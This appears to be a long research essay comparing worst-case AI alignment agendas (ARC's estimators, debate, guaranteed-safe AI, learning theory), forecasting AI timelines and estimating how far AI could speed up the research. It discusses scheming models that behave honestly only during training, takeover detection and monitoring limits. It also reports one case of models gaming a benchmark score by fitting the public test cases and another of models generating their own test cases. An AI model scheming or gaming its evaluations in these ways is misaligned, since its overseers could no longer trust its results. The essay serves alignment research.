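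The first version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three co-authors found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 revision uses the new definition. So even a proof about alignment can be wrong for a while, although other people can check the proof and find the error.

The guarantee also has demanding requirements, at least on paper. Let ρ be the stability factor (4 in the drug example) and d the number of levels of subclaims. The honest prover's guaranteed score is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and d = 5. The estimator has to be very accurate, because even errors much smaller than that matter. The theorem guarantees that the prover answers at least 95% of questions correctly only if it can find a suitable stable argument for all but about one question in 410,000. The estimator's computation also grows as q · 2^(3q), where q is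 the number of subclaims at each level. Going from two subclaims to ten, at the same depth, multiplies it by about 84 million. These are upper limits and training may need far less, but nobody has yet proved that it does.

The theorem also assumes that humans judge the smallest questions correctly. Its guarantee applies if training comes close to an equilibrium, in which neither AI could gain much by changing its strategy, but the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent will find one. The guarantee also covers only average correctness over questions drawn from a fixed source, so a model that answered truthfully 99.99% of the time but lied when it had a chance to seize power would easily satisfy it.

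Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), where Irving did this work, acknowledges that this gap is a separate research problem. AISI's *Learning Theory* lists ways a model could do well in training and still act unsafely elsewhere, for example because its inputs change or somebody deliberately gives it a bad prompt. A scheming model might play the debate game honestly only until training ends. Developers could reduce that risk by continuing to train the model during use and by giving it only work in which an occasional wrong answer does little damage. But both precautions fail if a single wrong answer can cause a catastrophe.

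Researchers have tested simpler debates with language models as both debaters and judges, with some encouraging results on standard datasets. Debate theory now has much more funding than Kosoy's. Irving has left the institute to become chief scientist of Resolution, a new nonprofit. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring targets and computing needs. Not all of the grant will go to debate. Irving expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, according to Reed (2026), who interviewed him in June, and Resolution is spreading its effort over several neglected lines of research.

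### Where each programme assumes the worst

All three programmes call for guarantees, but they guard against different things.

| Programme | What can go as badly as possible | What has to go well |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe AI | The AI's training and motives | The world model includes what really happens, and the specification covers every serious harm |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | How the environment behaves, within the true hypothesis | One hypothesis is true, users have definite goals and, in the results so far, no mistake is irreversible |
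| Debate | What a dishonest prover argues | People judge small questions correctly, training finds good strategies, and later questions resemble those in training |

Christiano's worst-case standard concerns how AI systems learn. Debate doesn't meet it, because the theorems about debate assume that training goes well and that what the model learns carries over to new situations. Arb Research's label for the institute's work, "pessimistic" rather than "worst", therefore looks fair. Guaranteed-safe AI does better by this standard, because a valid proof holds however the AI learned and whatever its goals are. But like AI control, it restrains a model that may remain misaligned. A company that adopted it would also have to give up every use for which nobody could write a specification, while a rival might keep those uses.

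Kosoy avoids the question by designing the learner herself. If companies keep training transformers, someone will have to show that her theory applies to transformers. She thinks deep learning may already approximate the kind of learner she wants, but she has made investigating this a low priority, partly because other academics are working on it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more capable. Of the agendas compared here, only ARC's is meant to make ordinary training produce an aligned model without assuming that training generalises well, which may be the hardest problem any of them has taken on.

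The programmes could help one another. People might use debate to look for gaps in a safety specification, and Kosoy expects her theory to be useful for analysing debate. Combining them wouldn't remove the assumptions, though, because a specification in which debate found no gaps would be only as reliable as the debaters' training.

These agendas differ most in how useful they would be if only partly finished. Verified software is useful one component at a time. A verified firewall would keep out both human attackers and escaped AI agents, even if nobody ever wrote a world model that included people. The incidents of 2026 suggest that there will be plenty of both kinds of intruder.

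A partial theory of debate could still improve how developers supervise their models. They could adopt the estimator's role without meeting all the conditions of the theorem, and would probably catch some errors that a lone reviewer would miss. If the prover's score stayed below the level an honest prover can guarantee, that would also warn them that either training had failed or the questions didn't have arguments of the right kind. A good score would be harder to interpret, because the developers couldn't be sure the estimator was strong enough.

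Kosoy's theory would be worth much less if it were only half finished. A developer couldn't use results about slot machines to align a model, and the part that deals with users and their goals comes near the end of her plan. She argues that an incomplete theory would still help people think, as concepts like heat and work help engineers reason about engines without calculating anything. But engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out those concepts.

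## How much time there is and how fast this research has moved

The weakness of a half-finished theory matters only if time runs out before researchers finish it. Forecasts of when time will run out range from about a year to several decades. ARC's record since 2021 gives some idea of how fast worst-case research moves, though ARC's predictions are hard to compare with one another.

### Forecasts of the deadline

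The shortest timelines among prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. It tracks two milestones. An AI company has a "superhuman AI researcher" once it would rather replace all its human researchers with AI than employ the best people in the world without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to Christiano's broadly superhuman AI.

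In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that one would probably arrive in 2027. They also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which began as part of ARC, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If the causes multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that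 large by November below 4%.

They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways, including these:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much employees say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
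| Run the full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The three trend lines leave out any further speed-up from automation, so progress could be faster than they predict. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on evidence from one company.

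Outsiders also can't check most of that evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. At 1.4, the same calculation would put AI's contribution at about 1.3 instead of 1.7, which would have surprised the forecasters much less. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which are rare in conceptual research.

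The slowest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) in April and May, before METR's investigation. The institute asked about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

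This milestone requires the AI to be on sale and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Those conditions might put the milestone a few years after a company first builds such a system, but they don't explain a gap of two decades.

The panel's short-term forecasts were too cautious in at least one case. METR measures the longest software tasks, by the time they would take a skilled person, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The median expert thought this would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey had closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had predicted much slower progress than occurred and experts somewhat slower, while the leaders of AI companies had predicted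 slightly faster progress. Anyone who assumed that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

Kokotajlo's group has made the opposite mistake. Its AI 2027 scenario, published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75%. The group's forecasts also change a lot. In three months, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would give up all their software engineers to keep moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

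Given these records, the next few years deserve more weight than the panel gave them, but 2027 is far from certain. The group could easily move its dates again if METR's estimate for Anthropic turned out to be too high.

### How much delay is achievable

The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues want companies to slow down, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

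Christiano forecasts a delay of months or years, not decades, if people do a great job of buying time. He doubts they could manage four years even with dramatic evidence of severe risk. He doesn't rule out a longer delay or argue against preparing for one.

He held much the same view four years ago. In a December 2022 discussion, he expected a delay of three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in a typical case where things were going badly. He gave institutional and political reasons for doubting that a delay would last longer.

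If broadly superhuman AI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027, a two-year delay would give researchers about three more years. A four-year delay, which Christiano doubts, would give them about five.

### What ARC predicted, and when

In 2021, the year he founded ARC, Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story. In *My research methodology*, he also gave perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, so only experiments would matter. He was optimistic partly because the problem had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier, and a series of ideas had since made it look less hopeless. He also thought that people working on theoretical problems surprisingly often either solve them or learn why they can't.

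By late 2022, ARC had a more specific plan for getting a model to reveal what it knows, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three challenges:

- defining formally what counts as an explanation;
- finding explanations specific enough to separate honest behaviour from tampering;
- checking whether a particular piece of behaviour happened for the reason given in an explanation.

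ARC expected significant progress within six months on the definition and the checking. It saw finding explanations as the main technical risk because nobody had a simple argument that it should be feasible. It planned to spend about 30% of its effort on finding them, instead of 70%.

Neither of the supposedly easier challenges was close to solved years later. Matolcsi, who joined in October 2023, wrote in 2025 that ARC's attempts at a formal language for such arguments hadn't got very far and that the project was now a low priority. ARC has also mostly put aside the checking. ARC may have made "significant progress" in those six months, since the phrase is vague, but anyone who planned on a quick solution would have been badly wrong. ARC did identify the main risk correctly. Christiano now says the fundamental bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all.

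Matolcsi reported in 2025 that his former colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. In 2026, Christiano estimated about 10%.

| Date | Forecast | What would have to happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25–50% | A strategy on paper with no plausible failure story | None |
| Late 2022 | "Significant progress" | Advances in defining explanations and in checking reasons | Six months |
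| 2025 | Usually 10–20%, as Matolcsi understood it | ARC's ambitious plans succeed | None stated |
| 2026 | About 10% | ARC can explain trained models automatically, including models trained on real-world data, and make estimates that sampling can't | Before broadly superhuman AI |

The 50% and 10% figures describe different events, so the drop between them may not reflect a steady loss of confidence. A strategy on paper needs no working software, whereas the 2026 goal requires methods that work on trained networks. The 2021 figure also has no deadline, so Christiano could have become more confident that a solution exists while becoming less confident that anyone will find it in time. Matolcsi's figure is second-hand, and different people may have had different plans in mind.

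The written strategy Christiano was looking for in 2021 still doesn't exist, because important parts of ARC's plan remain undefined. Five years without success is some evidence against quick success, though it isn't surprising for a goal with no deadline and at best even odds.

### Whether the new goal was progress or retreat

During 2025, ARC gave up its plan to score explanations piece by piece and took matching sampling as its goal.

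The change can be seen as progress because it gave ARC a way to measure failure. Researchers can compare an estimator's error with the error of random samples, whereas they couldn't tell how far the old formal language was from completion. Christiano thinks this is good news whether ARC succeeds or fails, because either will happen faster. ARC's results on random networks followed within about a year.

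The new goal may also deal with an older problem. In 2022 ARC considered the hope that an explanation would never need to be larger than the thing it explained, and found a counterexample in the Game of Life, a simulation where simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. The rules take perhaps 200 bits, but explaining a regularity in the grid might require analysing a particular pattern of 250 squares. Under the new goal, the explanation wouldn't have to contain such patterns, because the estimator may be able to search for them itself when given more time.

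The less flattering reading is that ARC moved to a problem it could make progress on and left the hard ones for later. Matolcsi compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another building the approach road in New York. The first team was studying loosely related questions in tiny networks, and the second was working out how to use explanations that nobody yet knew how to write. He worried that practising on networks trained for simple mathematical tasks would avoid the questions that concerned him most, such as which facts about the world an explanation may take for granted. One of ARC's researchers first defended a more limited goal, a formal framework that convincingly applied to neural networks. After discussing it with others, the researcher conceded that any realistic use in alignment would have to address Matolcsi's question.

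The change was probably progress, mainly because ARC can now find out if it is wrong. ARC also has to explain more than before, so the change doesn't look like a retreat in ambition. But the new goal hasn't reduced the remaining work, because ARC still has to handle trained networks, real data and models that tamper with their own supervision. An optimist will judge ARC's speed from 2025, when it began making measurable progress on its present problem, while a pessimist will start from 2021 and expect more changes of goal, each of which might take a year or two.

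### The chance of finishing in time

A simple calculation shows how the deadline and the pace of research combine. Suppose that the remaining work takes an exponentially distributed time, so that if researchers haven't finished by the start of a year, their chance of finishing during it is always the same. If the median time is m years and researchers have t years left, they finish with probability

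P = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

With a median of 10 years and three years left, this is 1 − 2^(−0.3), or about 19%. The table varies both numbers. Its last column uses the expert panel's median date of 2050.

| Median time needed | 1 year left | 3 years left | 5 years left | 10 years left | 24 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13% | 34% | 50% | 75% | 96% |
| 10 years | 7% | 19% | 29% | 50% | 81% |
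| 20 years | 3% | 10% | 16% | 29% | 56% |
| 50 years | 1% | 4% | 7% | 13% | 28% |

Christiano's 10% would fit three years with a median of about 20 years, or one year with a median between six and seven years. These are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured the median.

A delay of a few years helps in this model but doesn't make success likely. If the research takes a median of 10 years and one year is left, a two-year delay raises the chance of success from 7% to 19%, a four-year delay raises it to 29%, and a nine-year delay raises it to 50%.

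Someone who thinks researchers are equally likely to have one year or ten should average the 7% and 50% chances of success, which gives about 28%. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the ten-year case. A person can therefore expect superhuman AI soon and still have good reason to support slow research, if they give a later date a reasonable chance.

The model assumes that somebody will eventually solve the problem, which may be false. Christiano acknowledged in 2021 that worst-case alignment could be as hard as deciding whether P equals NP, which computer scientists have failed to do for more than 50 years. Suppose someone in 2021 gave the problem a 50% chance of being solvable, with a median time of 10 years if it was. After five years without a solution, they should put the chance that anyone will ever solve it at about 41%, and the chance of a solution within the next three years at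 only about 8%. Comparing ARC's figures without their deadlines is misleading because the time allowed changes the probability so much.

An exponential distribution also treats the work as a single obstacle that one good idea could remove at any moment. ARC's plan has several steps that build on one another, so in this respect the basic calculation overstates the chance of finishing early. If the work consisted of two equally long stages that researchers had to finish in order, and the overall median was still 10 years, the chance of finishing within three years would fall from 19% to 9%. With four stages it would be about 3%.

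This estimate could be too pessimistic if research speeds up. A new concept might remove several stages at once, or AI might take over much of the mathematics. If either tripled the speed of the remaining work, the median time to finish would fall from 10 years to a little over three, and the chance of finishing within three years would rise to 46%.

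## How much of the research AI can do

Worst-case research could finish in time if AI did most of the work. AI could also make it pointless to start now, if later systems can redo in weeks whatever people manage in the meantime. Both possibilities depend on which parts of the research AI can do. By the end of 2026, it was able to prove some of the hardest theorems in mathematics, but it was much less reliable at judging what was worth proving.

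### What AI did in 2026

On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it, several independently written checkers had accepted it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

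Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September an internal Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. This took 11 days, according to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI announced solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that blow up in finite time, and in October it released 722 mathematics papers at once. In theoretical computer science, an OpenAI model found the counterexample to ARC's conjecture about cumulative squared error. That result is far less famous, but it shows that AI can already settle a question from a worst-case research agenda.

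AI also got better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model decided what to try and what the results meant, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, though with only eight tasks the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores show no such acceleration, so the three-month figure may overstate how fast they are improving.

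Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models the research problems, but models do worse when they have to judge which problem is worth working on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers held strong opinions. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

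Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme. Epoch tested newer models the next month, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for any plan to have AI review AI research.

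### Checking a proof and choosing what to prove

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. It is worse if a careless definition makes a statement too easy to prove, because Lean will then accept a valid proof of something the author didn't mean.

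Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so. Working out what a formal statement means can also be hard. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture in Lean needs more than 10,000 lines beyond the standard library.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts in number theory had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Alignment researchers have no vetted statement to prove, and ARC doesn't have a formal definition of "mechanistic", let alone of "aligned".

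A successful proof can sometimes be evidence that its definitions are right. An AI system from the company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, using about 5,600 lines of essential definitions that, according to the Xena Project blog, nobody is known to have checked carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof succeeded, since mathematicians already believed the theorem and a version with wrong definitions would probably be false. Alignment research can't rely on this kind of evidence, because nobody knows in advance which theorem ought to be true.

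The work of each programme divides accordingly:

| Programme | What a computer can check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's estimators | Whether an estimate beats sampling on a given kind of network | Whether the method is mechanistic |
| ARC's no-coincidence conjecture | A formal proof or refutation | Whether circuits are a good guide to trained networks |
| ARC's explanations, anomaly detection and alignment target | Very little so far | What the definitions should be |
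| Guaranteed-safe AI | Whether software meets its specification | Whether the specification and world model leave out anything important |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Bounds on regret | Whether its theoretical agents resemble people and real AI systems |
| Debate | The theorems | Whether real judges and real training meet the theorems' conditions |

AI is well suited to the work in the first row, the search for estimators. In his overview for ARC, Mike Winer calls this search "extremely parallelizable" and imagines one academic working on transformers while another works on Turing machines. AI systems could work on many such problems at once. Winer thinks the problem of real-world data currently requires too much background to hand out this way, though he expects that people could separate out parts of it with some effort.

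An example in the same overview involves the Riemann hypothesis. The task is to estimate what share of the numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. An ARC-style estimator presumes that odd and even counts are equally common and that the numbers are independent of one another, so its answer is very close to half. If the numbers really behaved like coin tosses, the surplus of one kind over the other would typically be about √(2³⁰), or 33,000. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the surplus grows hardly any faster than the square root of the range's length. So AI has now helped to prove something close to what ARC was willing to presume, but the proof doesn't change the estimate. ARC still lacks a way to tell which presumptions are safe for a trained network and which its structure breaks, and nobody has yet turned this problem into a statement that a computer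 could check.

Proofs have also been checked before people understood them. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his machine checks had all succeeded by 21 November. A day later, his 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. Avigad and colleagues describe most of the write-ups in OpenAI's October release as impenetrable. A worst-case agenda could use an algorithm that nobody fully understood, provided that the guarantee was sound and covered the right thing. But its researchers would struggle to learn what to try next from an impenetrable proof.

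### First-hand reports from these agendas

One entrant in ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge left almost all of the research, ideas and experiments to language models. The entrant began by running GPT-5.5 in a loop to improve an estimator. When the score suddenly got much better, a different model investigated and found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the method to the public test cases. The entrant added checks and later had Claude Fable direct the work. Fable then started generating its own test cases, and the entrant banned their use for scoring.

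The models produced a list of 69 rejected ideas, each with the measurements that ruled it out. They also found a statistical error in their own analysis that had reversed at least one verdict. Claude, which wrote half of the report, advised readers to treat any figure in the text as unverified until somebody had recalculated it from the raw data. One person got a lot of useful work out of a few subscriptions. But the entrant could catch the cheating because the task had a numerical score and an independent way to measure it.

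Optimizing for the score also led the models away from what ARC wants. They rejected the cumulant methods, whose error from bias alone was at least 17 times the total error of their best sampling method at the time. They settled on an improved form of sampling, which was the right choice for the leaderboard.

ARC expects to use much more AI. It was already inviting expressions of interest from automation engineers in 2025, and Christiano advertised for an automation lead when he returned. A listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, apparently for that job, offers $200,000–600,000 to someone who would build AI systems to speed up technical research. The salary suggests that ARC takes this seriously, but neither ARC nor any of the other programmes has published a measurement of how much faster AI makes its research.

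### The bottleneck

Suppose that AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, and that the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 70% of the work ten times as fast, this is 1 / (0.3 + 0.07), or about 2.7. In the completion-time model, a median of 10 years falls to 3.7, and the chance of finishing within three years rises from 19% to about 43%. Other assumptions give:

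| Share of work AI speeds up | Speed-up for that share | Overall speed-up | Chance of finishing in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 19% |
| 70% | 1.8 times | 1.5 | 26% |
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 | 31% |
| 70% | 10 times | 2.7 | 43% |
| 70% | Unlimited | 3.3 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 | 67% |

Making AI infinitely fast at the 70% of the work it can speed up would add only 7 percentage points to the 43%. Extending the tenfold speedup to 90% of the work would add 24 points. In the main example, the work that AI can't speed up would grow from 30% of researchers' time to 81%.

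Nobody has measured either number for worst-case research. The 1.8 in the table comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot in which people tried to make a model-training script run faster. With Claude Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. The speedup over working without AI should be larger, assuming the older model helped. For formal proof, even tenfold may be too low. Anthropic's model finished Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, while the mathematician Kevin Buzzard was still formalising a more modern proof. The share is harder to guess. I would guess it is well below 70% for defining what to align a model to and well above 70% for ARC's estimators.

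Christiano's worries about AI help correspond to different parts of this formula. If AI's conceptual work is "slop", polished but poor, then f is smaller than it looks. If people have little attention to spare, the time spent checking AI's work has to be added as a separate term. If reviewing takes an extra 10% of the project's original length, the overall speed-up drops from 2.7 to 2.1, and the chance of finishing in three years drops from 43% to 36%. A short deadline limits s, because extra copies of a model don't help much with steps that must be done in sequence.

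AI may also bring the deadline closer. A reader of one essay on automating alignment research argues that AI development may be easier to automate than alignment research, because companies can judge it by revenue or chip production and can try again after a failure. If AI sped up both kinds of research 2.7 times, three years would shrink to 1.1 and the chance of success would go back to 19%. Forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's already allow for this acceleration, so applying it to a three-year estimate taken from them would count it twice.

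### When nobody can mark the work

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, explain why the slop might be hard to recognise. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts disagree about what counts as a good answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge. As Wentworth argues, training on human approval favours the errors that people tend to miss.

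The argument applies even if the AI isn't scheming. A research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Errors can also be correlated. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a model's safety. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in 10 billion. If the papers all rely on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as 10%.

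Although Geoffrey Irving co-authored the paper, it concludes that existing forms of debate don't deal properly with correlated evidence of this kind. Formal proofs avoid part of the problem, but deciding whether a theorem's assumptions describe a real model is still a fuzzy task.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He expects AI to do well at research that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods, and worries most about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. He would start by automating experimental research on a large scale. This could test ways of supervising AI and show how models generalise, which would help people decide how far to trust AI's conceptual work.

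By Carlsmith's classification, the theorems in worst-case agendas are among the easiest research to check, but the definitions are among the hardest. He thinks mainstream alignment research is mostly like ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. AI may therefore help more evenly across mainstream research, which is a reason to work on it.

### Waiting for better AI, or preparing problems for it

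Carlsmith also gives the best argument for leaving the hard work to future AI. He defines an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) as an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the top human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would also qualify. So if people could solve the whole problem themselves, they could also build an MVP, and it would probably be quicker to build one and have it do the remaining research. He is cautiously optimistic that people could build one without any major conceptual advance.

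Whether it makes sense to wait depends on how much of the work the future AI speeds up. Suppose a project would take people 10 years, with three years of choosing definitions and seven of technical work. In two years, an AI arrives that works ten times as fast. The total time to finish is then:

| What people do for the first two years | AI speeds up only technical work | AI speeds up everything |
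|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Technical work | 5.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Definitions | 3.7 years | 2.8 years |

If AI will speed up everything, two years of work now saves about ten weeks, and the researchers should probably do something else. If it will speed up only the technical work, starting with the definitions saves two years. Every plan in the middle column would miss a three-year deadline. A one-year delay would be enough for the plan that starts with the definitions to finish in time, but the others would need a delay of at least two and a half years.

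The case for waiting also assumes that people can trust the AI. Worst-case research is meant for situations where current methods have failed, and an AI built with those methods might be seeking reward or scheming. People couldn't safely take its advice on what "aligned" should mean, but they could still use its machine-checked proofs, provided they had chosen the statements to be proved. That is a strong reason to prepare precise problems now.

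Preparing them may be harder than it sounds, because researchers often find the right definition by trying to prove things with the wrong one. Winer says that progress on ARC's technical problems has clarified its overall picture, which has led to further technical progress. People who spent two years writing definitions without testing them might end up with bad ones. AI could help by reducing the work each test takes. If a model can refute a conjecture soon after somebody proposes it, as happened with ARC's hope for a formal substitute for "mechanistic", researchers can abandon a bad idea sooner.

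The three years allowed for definitions may be optimistic too, since ARC was already trying to define "explanation" in 2022 and still has no settled definition. If people took ten years to settle the definitions, the project would miss a three-year deadline by seven years, even with an AI that proved every theorem instantly.

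## What success would require and which milestones would show it

Settling the definitions is only the first of eight steps needed for worst-case research to make an AI system safer. ARC's plan is the most detailed, so it gives the best idea of the other seven. Researchers would next have to solve a base case, extend the solution to trained networks and then to real-world data, and keep the method's overhead low enough for developers to accept. Somebody would also have to specify good behaviour, engineers would have to make the method work at full scale, and companies racing each other would have to adopt it.

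### From theory to a safer system

Defining a precise target requires a few very good theorists and almost no computing power. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has five full-time researchers and still can't define "mechanistic", which already causes problems in its public contest. The contest's automatic score doesn't show whether a method is mechanistic, so ARC set aside prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 to award at its own discretion.

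Outsiders can do much of the work on the base case, networks with random weights, because the problems are self-contained. The AIcrowd contest's prize pool of a little over $150,000 was enough to attract serious entries. ARC's algorithms also need ordinary engineering. They use fewer arithmetic operations than sampling, but Hilton says they often take longer to run because nobody has seriously tried to make them fast on real hardware.

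Explaining trained networks requires new mathematics first and access to training runs later, because ARC has to build the explanation while the network trains. Researchers can develop the mathematics on tiny networks at little cost, but only an AI company can let them try it on a frontier model. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) points out that most of the computing power probably goes into pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. Researchers would have to start building the explanation then, before anyone knew which later behaviour it would be needed for. If the model kept learning after its release, they would have to keep updating the explanation.

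Researchers need assumptions about where real-world data come from. In his overview for ARC, Winer suggests treating the inputs as random noise passed through an image-generating network with unknown weights. He says ARC once didn't know how to approach this problem but now has a list of bounded technical questions that it hasn't yet worked on. A few statisticians could start on these now if ARC had time to brief them.

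The alignment tax is easier to judge as a delay. Suppose that the computing power available for training quadruples every year. A company whose method multiplies the cost of training by k is then behind an equally rich rival by

log k / log 4 years

ARC aims to explain a network using as much compute as training it took, which gives k = 2 and a delay of six months. Christiano once gave 1.01 and 101 as examples of how widely such a factor might vary. The first would mean a delay of less than three days, and the second more than three years. A company could avoid the delay by buying more chips, or a government could remove the competitive disadvantage by requiring every company to use the method.

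The compute needed to explain a network also has to stay low relative to the compute needed to train it as models grow. Suppose explanation compute grows as training compute raised to the power 1.1, and a frontier training run uses 10¹⁵ times as much compute as a toy one. The ratio of explanation compute to training compute would then be 10^1.5, or about 32 times, higher for the frontier model. With a power of 1.2, it would be 1,000 times higher. Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training, so researchers should measure this exponent as soon as they can explain trained networks of several sizes.

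ARC also has to decide which probabilities its estimator should calculate. Christiano doesn't expect it ever to show that a model is "trying" to take over. He would use it to estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated, and he expects that probability to rise sharply when the model starts an attempt. A successful takeover might leave nothing for investigators to find, so he suggests estimating what an imaginary investigation would find at the most damning moment, with every AI switched off. He thinks reliable estimates of this kind would provide most of what ARC wants, though they would still be "far from bulletproof".

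One reader objected that alignment isn't a property of a network. Whether an employee followed a manager's wishes depends on what the request was for, whether the manager was mistaken and whether there was time to ask, and none of that is in the employee's head. The objection is a good reason not to expect studying weights to produce a complete definition of good behaviour. It matters less for Christiano's narrower aim. The same reader accepted that people can specify some violations fairly precisely, such as hiding information or doing something irreversible without confirmation. Lawyers, auditors and security specialists could help to list such violations without waiting for ARC's theory.

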